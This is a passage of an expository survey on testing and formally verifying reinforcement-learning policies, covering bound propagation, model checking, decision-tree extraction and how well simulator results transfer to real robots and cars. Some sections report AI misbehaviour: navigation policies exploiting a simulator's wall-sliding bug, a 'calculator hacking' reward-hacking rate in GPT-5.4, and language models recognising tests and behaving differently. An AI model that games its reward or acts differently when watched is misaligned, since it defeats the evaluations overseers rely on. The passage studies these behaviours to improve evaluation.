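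Since d and t lie between 0 and 1, d − t lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, as does h₂. The left engine's score therefore lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't rule out a score above 1.6. The true maximum is 1, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive. The bounds are loose because the calculation treats the two units as unrelated.

Splitting the region tightens them. If the engineer cuts it in half at d = 0.5 and bounds each half separately, the proof succeeds:

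| Region | h₁ at most | h₂ at most | Left engine's score at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| d from 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| d from 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the main engine's score were 1.2, these bounds would still be too loose. Also cutting at t = 0.5 gives four regions, each with a maximum score of 1, which is tight enough.

The number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each of the spacecraft's eight inputs in half gives 256 regions, and cutting each into ten gives 100 million. Modern tools often need far fewer because they track some of the relationships between units and split regions selectively.

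### Why the general problem is hard

No known verification method is fast on every network. Marzari and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that verification is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also give fast solutions to a large class of other hard problems.

The reason is that ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. Take the condition "A or B or not C", with 1 for true and 0 for false. A network can compute:

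1 − max(0, 1 − A − B − (1 − C))

This equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The inputs could also be fractions, but A − max(0, 2A − 1) is zero only when A is 0 or 1, so the network can detect them. An engineer could then use a verifier to find out whether any input satisfies hundreds of such conditions at once. A verifier that always answered quickly would be a fast solver for every such puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that no such solver exists.

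NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and individual proofs may be quick. When Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama checked a Pong-playing network around five game states, the exact solver Reluplex took 12 seconds for one state and between two and eleven minutes for three others. It hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

Finding every observation that leads to an unsafe action is harder still. In benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues report, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe region of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, while approximate methods found about 90% of it in under 13 seconds. For a spacecraft-landing network, one approximate method found 75% of the unsafe region in 85 seconds without including any safe observations.

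### Proofs about whole runs

A single unsafe action may do no harm, as in the forced-steering experiment by Pang and colleagues, and a long series of actions that each looked reasonable can end in a crash. Marzari and colleagues therefore define a separate, multi-step problem. Safety requires that:

sₜ ∉ S_unsafe for every starting state s₀ in X₀ and every time t ≥ 0

X₀ is the set of starting states, and S_unsafe contains the states that count as failures, such as collisions.

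One approach extends bound propagation to the physics. The tool starts with a box containing all the starting states and bounds the actions the policy could take there. It then uses a model of the physics to compute a new box containing every possible next state, and repeats. Each box is slightly too large, and the excess compounds. At 5% excess per step, the box is about 11 times too wide after 50 steps, which is one second of the spacecraft's flight, and 130 times too wide after 100. Mitsch says in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that in practice this limits guarantees to a few seconds at most, which is of little use for a flight lasting hours.

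Mitsch proposes splitting verification into two proofs. An engineer first writes rules about which actions are acceptable in which situations, such as braking fully when the car ahead is too close. A theorem prover then proves that any controller that obeys the rules stays safe indefinitely. The second proof shows that the network obeys the rules, and it covers one decision at a time, which avoids following the network through thousands of steps. However, someone has to find rules strict enough to guarantee safety and loose enough for a trained policy to satisfy.

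### Model checking against an explicit simulator

If an environment has a limited number of states, software can examine every state the policy could reach. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that does this with Storm, a probabilistic model checker. The developer supplies a model that lists the environment's states and actions and the probability of each outcome. Starting from the initial state, the tool runs the policy network to get its action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The resulting model has only the policy's chosen action in each state, so the only uncertainty left is which outcome follows.

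Suppose a much simplified spacecraft is either high, low, landed or crashed. From high, the policy brings it low with probability 0.9, and otherwise it stays high. From low, it lands with probability 0.95, crashes with probability 0.01 and drifts back up with probability 0.04. The probabilities of eventually crashing satisfy:

c_high = 0.9 × c_low + 0.1 × c_high

c_low = 0.01 + 0.04 × c_high

The solution is c_high = c_low = 0.01/0.96, or about 1.04%. This is the exact failure rate in the model, with no sampling error and no limit on the length of a run.

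The network can be any size, because the tool only has to run it. The number of states is the main constraint. The table shows results from a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

| Environment | States in the model | States the policy can reach | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 | 14 | under 1 second |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 5 seconds |
| James Bond (simplified Atari game) | 172,032 | 159,744 | 33 minutes |
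| Avoiding two obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 56 minutes |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 70 minutes |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | failed |

On the frozen lake, where the player often slips in an unintended direction, the policy had an 18% chance of falling into the water. One taxi policy had no chance of running out of fuel.

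Even a coarse version of the spacecraft simulator would be larger than any of these. Rounding each of the six continuous observations to ten values and keeping the two leg sensors gives four million combinations, without modeling wind or uneven ground.

The method above assumes that the policy always takes its most probable action, as in the tests by Betten and colleagues. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) instead includes every action that the policy might take, weighted by its probability. In a climbing game, a policy that always took its most probable action never collided with a falling object, but it was certain to collide eventually when it chose actions at random according to its own probabilities. This result covers unlimited time, so even a tiny risk at each step could make a collision certain. The difference may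 be much smaller in a game of ordinary length.

Including more actions also takes longer. In a grid with two moving obstacles, the number of states rose from 625 to 15,625 and the time from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes, but the probability of a collision within 100 steps was 0.84 either way. The method also requires a policy whose action depends only on the current state.

A proof may not need the policy's action in every state. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) estimates each state's safety twice, assuming first the worst and then the best possible action wherever it hasn't yet queried the policy. If a state is safe under the worst actions or unsafe under the best, that result holds whatever the policy does in the unqueried states. The method queries the policy where its choice matters most, then recalculates both estimates.

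In a small grid with lava surrounded by slippery tiles, 33 queries were enough to classify all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. When the queries were in random order, the method had to query nearly all 196 states. A policy that avoids the lava from every adjacent tile can't fall in, so its actions elsewhere don't affect its safety.

The best-case calculation also determines which test cases are solvable. Betten and colleagues could confirm that a case was solvable only when one of their policies passed it. Pranger and colleagues applied the calculation to drone controllers in a model with 25,517 states. At the strongest of five wind settings, they found 775 states from which the controller was unsafe even though a safe choice existed. They found 15 at the next strongest setting and none at the other three.

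In a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, similar states were grouped and a fifth of each group was tested. If all the tested states in a group passed, the whole group was marked as safe. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but it no longer guaranteed safety, because a failure among the untested states could go unnoticed.

### Extracting a decision tree

Another way to make a proof manageable is to replace the network with something simpler. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network. A decision tree selects an action by checking a series of conditions, such as whether a ball is left of a certain point.

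VIPER runs the network, records its actions and trains a tree on them. It then runs the tree, records what the network would have done in the situations that the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on all the data. It repeats this many times and keeps the best tree. Mistakes matter more in some states than in others, so VIPER samples training examples in proportion to:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

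V(s) is the total reward expected if the network keeps control from state s. The second term is the expected reward if the agent takes the worst available action first. In Pong, moving the paddle the wrong way matters little while the ball is far away, but can lose a point when the ball is close. With these weights, a tree of 769 nodes played Atari Pong perfectly. An older method that treated all mistakes equally needed 7,967 nodes.

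Each path through a tree leads to one action and covers a simple region of inputs, so a solver can check the paths one by one. Bastani and colleagues took under three seconds per state to find how far the inputs could change before the Pong tree changed its action. The Reluplex times given earlier are for the same five states, but the network was trained separately from the one the tree imitated.

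A 31-node tree extracted for a toy version of Pong, in which the player must keep the ball from reaching the bottom of the screen, played perfectly in 50 test games. The solver nevertheless found a starting position near the edge from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. Proof has a clear advantage over testing here, because 50 games without a miss are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%.

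Adding one node to the tree fixed the fault, as did lengthening the paddle. The solver then proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses. It only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, since the same argument then applies again, however long the game lasts.

But this proof applies only to the tree. The original network didn't lose from the position the solver found, and Bastani and colleagues say they had no way of knowing whether it lost from others. A developer can avoid this problem by deploying the tree instead of the network, if the tree performs well enough.

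That is harder for complex tasks. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly lower than the network. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) notes that small trees trained to imitate complex policies can perform poorly, and that optimising a small tree directly can do much better than VIPER. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) point out that extracted trees often remain too large for people to understand reliably. They simplify a tree step by step, keeping each change only if a test shows that performance hasn't dropped unacceptably.

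If the developer deploys the network instead of the tree, the proof is useful only to the extent that the two agree. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees with about 1,800 to 4,200 internal nodes per agent and measures agreement on 20,000 recorded decisions. Even perfect agreement on 20,000 independent decisions would allow a disagreement rate of 0.015%. At that rate, about 14% of 1,000-step runs could contain at least one disagreement, and one wrong action at a critical moment can cause a crash.

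In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) simplify the environment along with the policy. They learn a small model with a finite number of states and derive a limit on how much its probabilities can differ from those of the original environment. If the small model gives a 0.4% chance of a crash and the limit is 0.5 percentage points, the simplified policy's chance of crashing in the original environment is at most 0.9%. This guarantee holds with high probability and covers only the simplified policy, not the original network.

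### Graphs built from simulated runs

The training log can also supply the model. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) groups similar states from recorded runs into the nodes of a graph. Each node has a readable description, such as "near the start", and the links between nodes record how often the policy moved from one to another. A separately trained network estimates the risk at each node, and the model checker Storm checks whether the policy is likely enough to reach its goal without passing through a risky node.

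Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each of three tasks, two in navigation and one in simulated insulin dosing. However, the graph often misrepresented the policy. The action it showed matched the policy's own action at 83% of nodes in one navigation task, 51% in the other and 37% in insulin dosing.

A violation in the graph does not prove that the policy is unsafe, although Le and colleagues say it does. If one run goes from A to B and another from B to C, the graph contains a route from A to C that the policy might never take. The graph can also lack a dangerous route because no recorded run took it, so Le and colleagues are right to treat the absence of violations as inconclusive.

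One experiment used a safety shield that hands control to a more cautious policy when the estimated risk is high. With the shield on, Storm found no violations in either navigation task, but a guided search reported 63 in one and 57 in the other. Some of these may not be real crashes, because the search alters states as it runs and reports a violation whenever the estimated risk crosses a threshold. Even so, a developer would be unwise to rely on Storm's finding of no violations.

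### Limits set by the requirement and the model

A proof covers only the requirement the engineer wrote down. If the requirement is only that the spacecraft never crashes or leaves the view, a policy that hovers over the pad without landing passes formal verification just as it passes the test oracle.

The model may also leave out important parts of the environment. Bastani and colleagues couldn't prove that their tree wins at Atari Pong because they had no equations for the game's physics. Their proof that a cart keeps its pole upright uses simplified physics and covers only the first 10 steps of a 200-step run. Gross, Jansen and colleagues let developers train a policy in one environment and verify it against a separately written model, without requiring a formal link between the two. If that model leaves out the wind, the proof doesn't cover windy landings, and if it copies the spacecraft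 simulator's thruster bug, the proof has the same error as a test run in that simulator.

Proof has its clearest advantage when failures are extremely rare. The testing time Butler and Finelli calculated grows as the permitted failure rate falls, while the work needed for a proof doesn't depend on how rare a failure is. But a proof can't justify more confidence than the engineer has in the model and in the verification software. Mitsch notes that this software often contains a lot of code that has to be correct. Mitsch suggests deriving a monitor from the model. During operation, the monitor would check whether the real system still behaves as the proof assumed, and switch to a simpler, proven controller if it doesn't.

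Developers can also use ordinary tests to check the model, by running the policy from the same starting states in both the model and the full simulator and looking for differences. When a verifier reports a failure, they can replay it in the simulator. If the policy fails there too, they have found a fault in the policy. If it doesn't, the model or the bounds may be wrong.

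## Whether simulator results hold elsewhere

A failure count, statistical limit or proof about a policy applies only to the simulator and situations that the tester chose. Researchers have checked whether such results carry over by testing policies in simulated situations that differ from those they were trained in, and by running the same policies in a simulator and on real machines.

Policies that do well in familiar simulated situations often fail when those situations change slightly. Simulators that imitate a particular robot's surroundings have ranked policies in nearly the right order, but the simulated success rates were sometimes wrong by tens of percentage points. Most policies in these studies learned by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than by maximizing reward. Testers treat both kinds of policy the same way, but the difference matters when a policy could have learned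 to exploit its simulator.

### Memorised levels and memorised tasks

A policy that has driven the same few tracks thousands of times can do well by learning where to turn on each one. Early researchers in reinforcement learning usually tested a policy in the game it had trained on, so a high score couldn't rule this out. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect with CoinRun, a platform game whose levels come from a computer program. They trained policies on a fixed set of levels and tested them on new ones from the same program. Policies that had trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on the new ones, and some difference remained even with 16,000. (Later researchers used the same game to study policies that learn the wrong goal.)

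New levels from the same program are a mild test because they vary only in ways that the training levels did. A tester can go further by changing something that stayed fixed throughout training.

Developers of robot arms often use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks with written instructions. Its training and test environments are often nearly identical (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026, *RoboLab*), so Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings in *LIBERO-PRO*. Models that had scored above 90% on the standard tests dropped to 0%. Some still made the same grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object, and some produced the same actions when the instruction was gibberish. The standard score had measured how well the models could repeat movements from training.

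RoboLab avoids the overlap by testing only policies trained on recordings of a real robot. It has 120 tabletop tasks, such as putting fruit in a bowl, and Yang and colleagues ran each of five policies ten times per task. The best policy, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 28.0% of runs, while the others succeeded in 3.4% to 15.5%. When the same tasks were given with vaguer instructions, π0.5's success rate fell to 15.3%.

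The low scores could be due to the tasks or to the simulated camera images, since both were new to the policies. Further tests suggest that the images were not the main problem for π0.5. On two easy tasks in the same simulator, it succeeded in at least 90% of runs under every change of lighting. Moving the camera on the robot's wrist reduced its success rate to 60%, while moving the external camera left it at 85%. A developer could learn from these results, but not from the overall score of 28.0%, that the wrist camera needs careful mounting.

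### Paired routes in Fail2Drive

A drop in performance is easier to interpret if only one thing has changed. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) has 100 pairs of short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting positions and traffic. One contains a standard CARLA situation, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, and the other contains a changed version, such as an animal crossing instead.

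They ran seven learned driving models on every route with three random seeds, which makes 300 runs per model on each type of route. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on language use in driving models, gives the formula for the relative change in a score M:

relative change = 100 × (M_changed − M_standard) / M_standard

SimLingo's success rate, for instance, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, a relative change of −30.6%.

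| Driving model | Success, standard routes | Success, changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

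The average relative drop for the seven learned models was 22.8%. Failure rates can change by more than this. PlanT 2.0's nearly tripled, from 15% to 42%. The models' ranking also changed. SimLingo fell from second on the standard routes to fourth on the changed ones, so a developer who chose a model by its standard score could have chosen badly.

The last row is for a hand-written driving program that receives exact information about its surroundings from the simulator. Its success shows that nearly all the changed routes are solvable, so a driver with that information could have avoided most of the learned models' additional failures.

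The details are more useful than the average. Gerstenecker and colleagues report them as a combined score, the harmonic mean of the success rate and CARLA's driving score, with a maximum of 100. Four models did well enough on the standard routes for a closer look:

- When a wall blocked the road, all four fell from about 100 to 0. Most of the walls carried a large photograph of a road, and some models steered along the road in the picture. TransFuser++ also hit the wall, although it has a laser scanner that measures distance.
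- PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 at roadworks when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign that blocked the lane.
- SimLingo fell from 98.5 to 19.7 when a group of pedestrians walked along its lane. It collided in 87% of those runs.
- Models did much better when they only had to ignore something harmless, such as roadworks in the next lane, or stop for an unfamiliar object. Their average drop in the stopping tests was 7.2%.

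PlanT 2.0 doesn't use a camera. The simulator gives it the position of every object, so poor vision can't explain the crash at the roadworks. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to associate particular CARLA objects with particular manoeuvres, but hadn't learned a general way to tell which parts of the road were free.

The paper limits its claims to simulation and describes robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. Even "necessary" may be too strong for individual tests. A model could fail to recognise a crocodile in CARLA because of how the simulator draws it, and still stop for a real animal. A failure on a changed route is good evidence of a fault in the simulated driver, but a developer would still need to check whether the fault appears on the road.

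### Policies that exploit simulator errors

Training reinforces any behaviour that earns reward in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. For example, a policy could learn to rely on the faulty thrusters in the spacecraft simulator. Changing the ground or the wind wouldn't reveal the problem, because every test would use the same faulty thrusters.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) cites an example from robot navigation. For *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues scanned a laboratory to make a virtual copy and ran nine navigation models in both. In the simulator, a robot that hit a wall at an angle slid along it instead of stopping. Policies had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts that a real robot can't.

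The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In simulation, a policy that was better at sliding appeared to be better at navigating. After the researchers adjusted the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844.

More testing in the original simulator wouldn't have uncovered this problem. The robot still reached its goal in each run where it slid along a wall, so an oracle that checked only for arrival would have passed every one, and the 3/n bound on the failure rate would have tightened with each run. An oracle that counted wall contact as a failure would have caught the behaviour, but the tester would have had to suspect it first.

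Running the policy in a second simulator can help, because a trick that depends on one program's collision rules will probably fail in another. Li and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation in a different physics simulator and again found a good match with real results. Two simulators can still share an error, such as leaving out the flexing of a robot's arm.

Developers can also vary friction, mass or lighting at random during training, a method called domain randomisation. A trick that needs one exact value of friction then earns less reward on average. Randomisation does not correct an error present in every version of the simulator, such as letting the agent slide along walls.

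### The same robots in simulation and reality

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two laboratory set-ups, to find out whether a simulator can replace some of the tests on real robot arms. The policies in their study were trained on real data, so they could not have learned to exploit SIMPLER's errors. The results may therefore be better than a developer should expect for policies trained in the simulator itself.

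The researchers made the simulated arm move like the real one by replaying recorded commands and adjusting the stiffness and damping of its joints until it followed the recorded path. They made the images match by putting a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and copying real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm, a method they call visual matching. They also tried an alternative, variant aggregation, which tests each policy under many random backgrounds, lights and table textures and averages the results.

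The main comparison used six policies on one robot: three versions of RT-1 from different stages of training, RT-1-X, RT-2-X and Octo-Base. In the real tests, each policy had 75 attempts to pick up a drink can, 60 to move one object near another, and 54 to open or close a drawer. The exception was the least trained RT-1, which the operators stopped after two drawer attempts because it might have damaged the robot. Including tests on a second robot, the study covered about 1,500 runs.

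A developer who wants to choose between policies needs the right order, especially where the real difference is large. Li and colleagues therefore measured errors of ranking as well as correlation. For two policies i and j with real success rates Rᵢ and Rⱼ:

violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if simulation reverses their order, and 0 if it does not

Mean maximum rank violation measures how far a simulator's ranking of policies departs from their ranking in real runs. When the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. The metric is the average of each policy's largest violation, so a perfect ranking scores 0. Swapping two policies that succeed in 90% and 91% of real runs adds very little to the score, while swapping policies at 90% and 30% adds a lot.

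| Method of evaluation | Average ranking error | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, visual matching | 0.056 | 0.924 |
| SIMPLER, variant aggregation | 0.143 | 0.778 |
| Prediction error on recorded demonstrations | 0.375 | 0.308 |

The last row shows a common shortcut that needs no simulator, in which developers measure how closely a policy's actions match those in recordings it has not trained on. This measure predicted real success poorly, probably because a small error early in a run can put the robot in a position that the recordings don't contain.

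Making the simulated images only partly realistic didn't help. Without any visual matching, simulated and real success rates on the drawer tasks differed by an average of 27 percentage points. Correcting the textures on the drawer and the arm, without the photograph behind them, widened the difference to 33 points. Adding the photograph reduced it to 14 points. Li and colleagues suspect that the policies react badly to images whose parts don't match.

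The researchers also used the simulator to predict a weakness. In simulation, Octo-Base never succeeded when the robot arm had its original colours, but it succeeded in 29.3% of runs with one of the corrected versions. RT-1-X was less sensitive to the arm's colours. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and, as they had predicted from the simulation, Octo-Base's results worsened more than RT-1-X's. This is good evidence that at least some simulated failures can help testers find real ones.

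RoboLab's comparison with reality is much smaller. Yang and colleagues compared the simulated success of four of their policies with scores from RoboArena, a benchmark on real robots. The policies ranked in the same order on both, but with only four policies, a random order would match 1 time in 24. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.68. RoboArena's scores are Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons, so they can't be used to check whether the simulated success rates are accurate.

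### Why a correct ranking can come with a wrong failure rate

Suppose three policies fail in 2%, 4% and 8% of real runs, and in 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8% of simulated runs. The ranking error is 0 and the correlation between simulated and real failure rates is 1, but every simulated rate is ten times too low. A buyer who accepts policies that fail in less than 1% of runs would accept all three based on the simulation, although none of them meets that requirement in real runs.

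The can-picking results show the same problem with real data. The table gives the results for five of the six policies under variant aggregation.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, after 15% of training | 92.0% | 81.3% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 49.0% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 0.6% |

Across all six policies, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.960. But RT-1-X failed in 51% of simulated runs and only 24% of real ones. With 75 real attempts, its true real-world failure rate could be from about 15% to 35%, so chance can't account for the difference.

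The ranking error for this task was 0.084. Simulation reversed the order of the top three policies, whose real success rates were within seven percentage points of one another, but this accounts for less than half of the error. The rest comes from Octo-Base and the least trained RT-1, which simulation also ranked in the wrong order, even though their real success rates differed by 16 points.

On the drawer tasks, variant aggregation got both the success rates and the ranking of policies wrong. The fully trained RT-1 succeeded in 87.0% of real runs but only 32.3% of simulated ones. RT-2-X succeeded in 48.1% of real runs and 35.3% of simulated ones, so it ranked above RT-1 in simulation. A developer relying on the simulated results would have rejected the better policy because of failures that didn't occur on the real robot. With visual matching, the correlation between simulated and real success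 rates on these tasks rose from 0.486 to 0.942.

Li and colleagues say they aim to give developers a signal that helps them improve policies. They don't claim to predict success rates, and they expect real tests to continue. Success rates are also more sensitive than rankings to small modelling choices. When the researchers changed the weight of the can or the friction of the gripper and drawers within plausible limits, success rates moved by up to 15%, but the ranking stayed good. Friction that is slightly too low makes the task harder for every policy, so the best policy still ranks first.

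### How paired trials correct simulated ones

If a simulator's success rates are wrong by a consistent amount, a small number of real tests can reveal the error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, turned this idea into a method called SureSim. The tester runs a small set of tests both on the robot and in the simulator, and a much larger set in the simulator only. The simplest version of the estimate is:

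estimate = average simulated score in the large set + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired set

One of their two policies had learned to put a toy tomato on a plate, and they tested whether it could do the same with other objects. A run scored 0 if the robot failed to grasp the object and 1 if it completed the task, with partial scores in between. For 60 paired objects, the average was 0.246 on the real robot and 0.188 in simulation. The simulator's scores were therefore too low by 0.058. A further 700 objects, in simulation only, averaged 0.174. The corrected estimate is:

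0.174 + 0.058 = 0.232

The 60 real scores alone give an estimate of 0.246, so the simulator's benefit has to come from greater precision. Real scores vary widely because some objects are much harder to pick up than others. Their variance was 0.104, which gives the average of 60 scores a standard error of about 0.042. The simulator also gave low scores to many of the hard objects, so the difference between real and simulated scores varied less, with a variance of 0.054. The correction is the average of these differences over the 60 real trials, and its standard error is about 0.030. The average of 700 simulated scores adds little uncertainty.

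Badithela and colleagues wanted a 90% confidence interval that stays valid with few tests and for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. Meeting this demanding guarantee reduces the gain from adding simulations. With 60 real tests and 700 simulations, SureSim narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16, saving over 25% of the real tests needed to reach that width with the robot alone. Each real test used a different object and took five runs from different starting positions, so the 60 scores required 300 runs on the robot.

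The correction helps only if the difference varies less than the real scores do. With a very large number of simulations, this requires:

ρ > σ_sim / (2 × σ_real)

ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores for the same test, and σ is the standard deviation of each set of scores. If real and simulated scores vary equally, the correlation has to be above 0.5. This correlation is between individual tests of one policy, whereas SIMPLER's compares the average success of different policies. A simulator can rank policies well and still be useless for predicting which objects one of them will drop.

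The second policy, π₀, had to put objects in a box. It is an earlier model in the same family as π0.5. In the table, "further tests" means tests in simulation only.

| | Tomato policy | π₀, four starting positions | π₀, three easier positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real average, 60 tests | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Simulated average, same tests | 0.188 | 0.820 | 0.932 |
| Simulated average, further tests | 0.174 | 0.772 | 0.928 |
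| Corrected estimate | 0.232 | 0.777 | 0.979 |
| Correlation, test by test | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |

In the last column, SureSim saved nothing. π₀ nearly always succeeded from the three easier positions, and the simulator did not predict which objects would cause the rare real failures, so subtracting the simulated scores only added noise. This is worrying for safety testing because a policy that is nearly ready for use will usually have few failures, which the simulator needs to predict.

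In the middle column, the corrected estimate is five points below the real average, although the real and simulated averages on the paired tests were almost equal, because the additional objects were harder for the policy in simulation. If the paired and additional objects are random samples from one collection, the lower figure is a reasonable correction for the paired objects happening to be easy. But the paired objects were mostly toy kitchen items, and the additional ones came from online collections of 3D models. Badithela and colleagues removed objects unlike the real ones, and they acknowledge that no suitable large collection of matching real and virtual objects exists. Their guarantee assumes that both sets come from the same source, so some of the five-point difference may only reflect a different choice of objects.

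Paired tests can't demonstrate very low failure rates with few real trials, either. Suppose a spacecraft completes 300 real landings without a crash, and each has a simulated counterpart. By the 3/n bound, the real failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. A million simulated landings could show that crashes are extremely rare in the simulator. But the 300 pairs can't rule out that up to 1% of landings succeed in simulation and crash in reality, so the bound on the real failure rate stays at 1%. The total-variation bound led to the same difficulty.

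Pairing simulated and real tests carefully can raise the correlation between their results without extra real runs. Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in both tests, since their policies involve chance. They also simulated 20 starting positions within a two-centimetre square around each real one and averaged the scores. A single simulated run predicts a real grasp poorly because a difference of a few millimetres may decide whether the grasp succeeds.

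### Learned video simulators

Building a simulated copy of a kitchen by hand takes time, and cloth and liquids are hard to model. A newer kind of simulator is a neural network trained on video. It receives a picture of the scene and the policy's next action, then generates the camera images that should follow. The policy reacts to those images, and the process repeats. A tester can create a new scene from a photograph or a written description.

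The Gemini Robotics team at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this approach in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot and checked the results against more than 1,600 real runs. The generated videos could predict which versions would do better, in both ordinary and unfamiliar scenes.

These simulators can fail in ways that a physics program rarely does. Badithela and colleagues warn that video simulators hallucinate and that accurate physical behaviour remains a major challenge. For example, a video network might show a cup rising with a gripper that never quite closed around it, which would turn a failed grasp into a success. DreamTest's learned model sometimes missed crashes in a similar way. SureSim's correction could work with video simulators because it needs only paired scores and makes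 no assumption about how the simulator works, but Badithela and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

### Driving on a track and in simulation

Testers of driving systems are particularly interested in individual failures because they often use simulation to decide which dangerous situations to try on a track. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues generated situations in simulation, chose some that were safe there and some that were unsafe, and repeated them with a real car at a test site. Most, but not all, of the situations that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track. Simulation was therefore a good way to choose track tests, but it could not reliably replace them.

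Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2022), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a small physical car with a detailed virtual copy, giving both the same kinds of corrupted and deliberately misleading camera images. Some results carried over from the virtual car to the physical one, so a developer could skip the physical test for those, but others did not, even though the copy was carefully made.

Real driving logs can also supply the paired data. Badithela and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Luo, Yang and colleagues that combines simulated tests with logged data from self-driving cars, and adjusts the size of the correction according to how well the two agree. Its confidence intervals can be narrow, but they rely on a variance estimate that may be too low when there are few real tests. When Badithela and colleagues tried the method on simulated robot tasks, its intervals could miss the true average more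 often as the number of simulations grew.

### Predictions fixed in advance

All these comparisons share a weakness, because researchers who already know the real results can adjust a simulator until it matches them. A stronger test is to write down the simulator's predictions before collecting the real results.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did something close to this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method, Deployment Simulation, tests language models, which produce text and don't control a machine. It takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. The share of these replies that contain some kind of misbehaviour is the predicted rate for the new model.

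For the model GPT-5.4, the researchers froze predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the real rates. They made one change to the procedure after the model's release, so the predictions weren't strictly fixed before deployment. Across this model and two earlier ones, for which they made the predictions in retrospect, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

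The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a way of earning reward in training without doing the task as intended, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Differences between the simulated and real software environments caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. On average, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least half.

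Language models add a complication because they sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues found that this happened far less often with the simulated conversations than with conventional safety tests, and about as often as in real use. The conversations came from real users, so they contained few of the signs that reveal an artificial test.

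## Experiments on why a policy acts as it does

The reason a policy crashes matters when a developer wants to fix the fault or guess what the policy will do in an untested situation. A developer couldn't learn that reason from a simulator's crash predictions alone, even if they were all correct. Researchers look for reasons by changing one thing at a time, either in the simulated world or inside the network, and checking how the policy's actions change.

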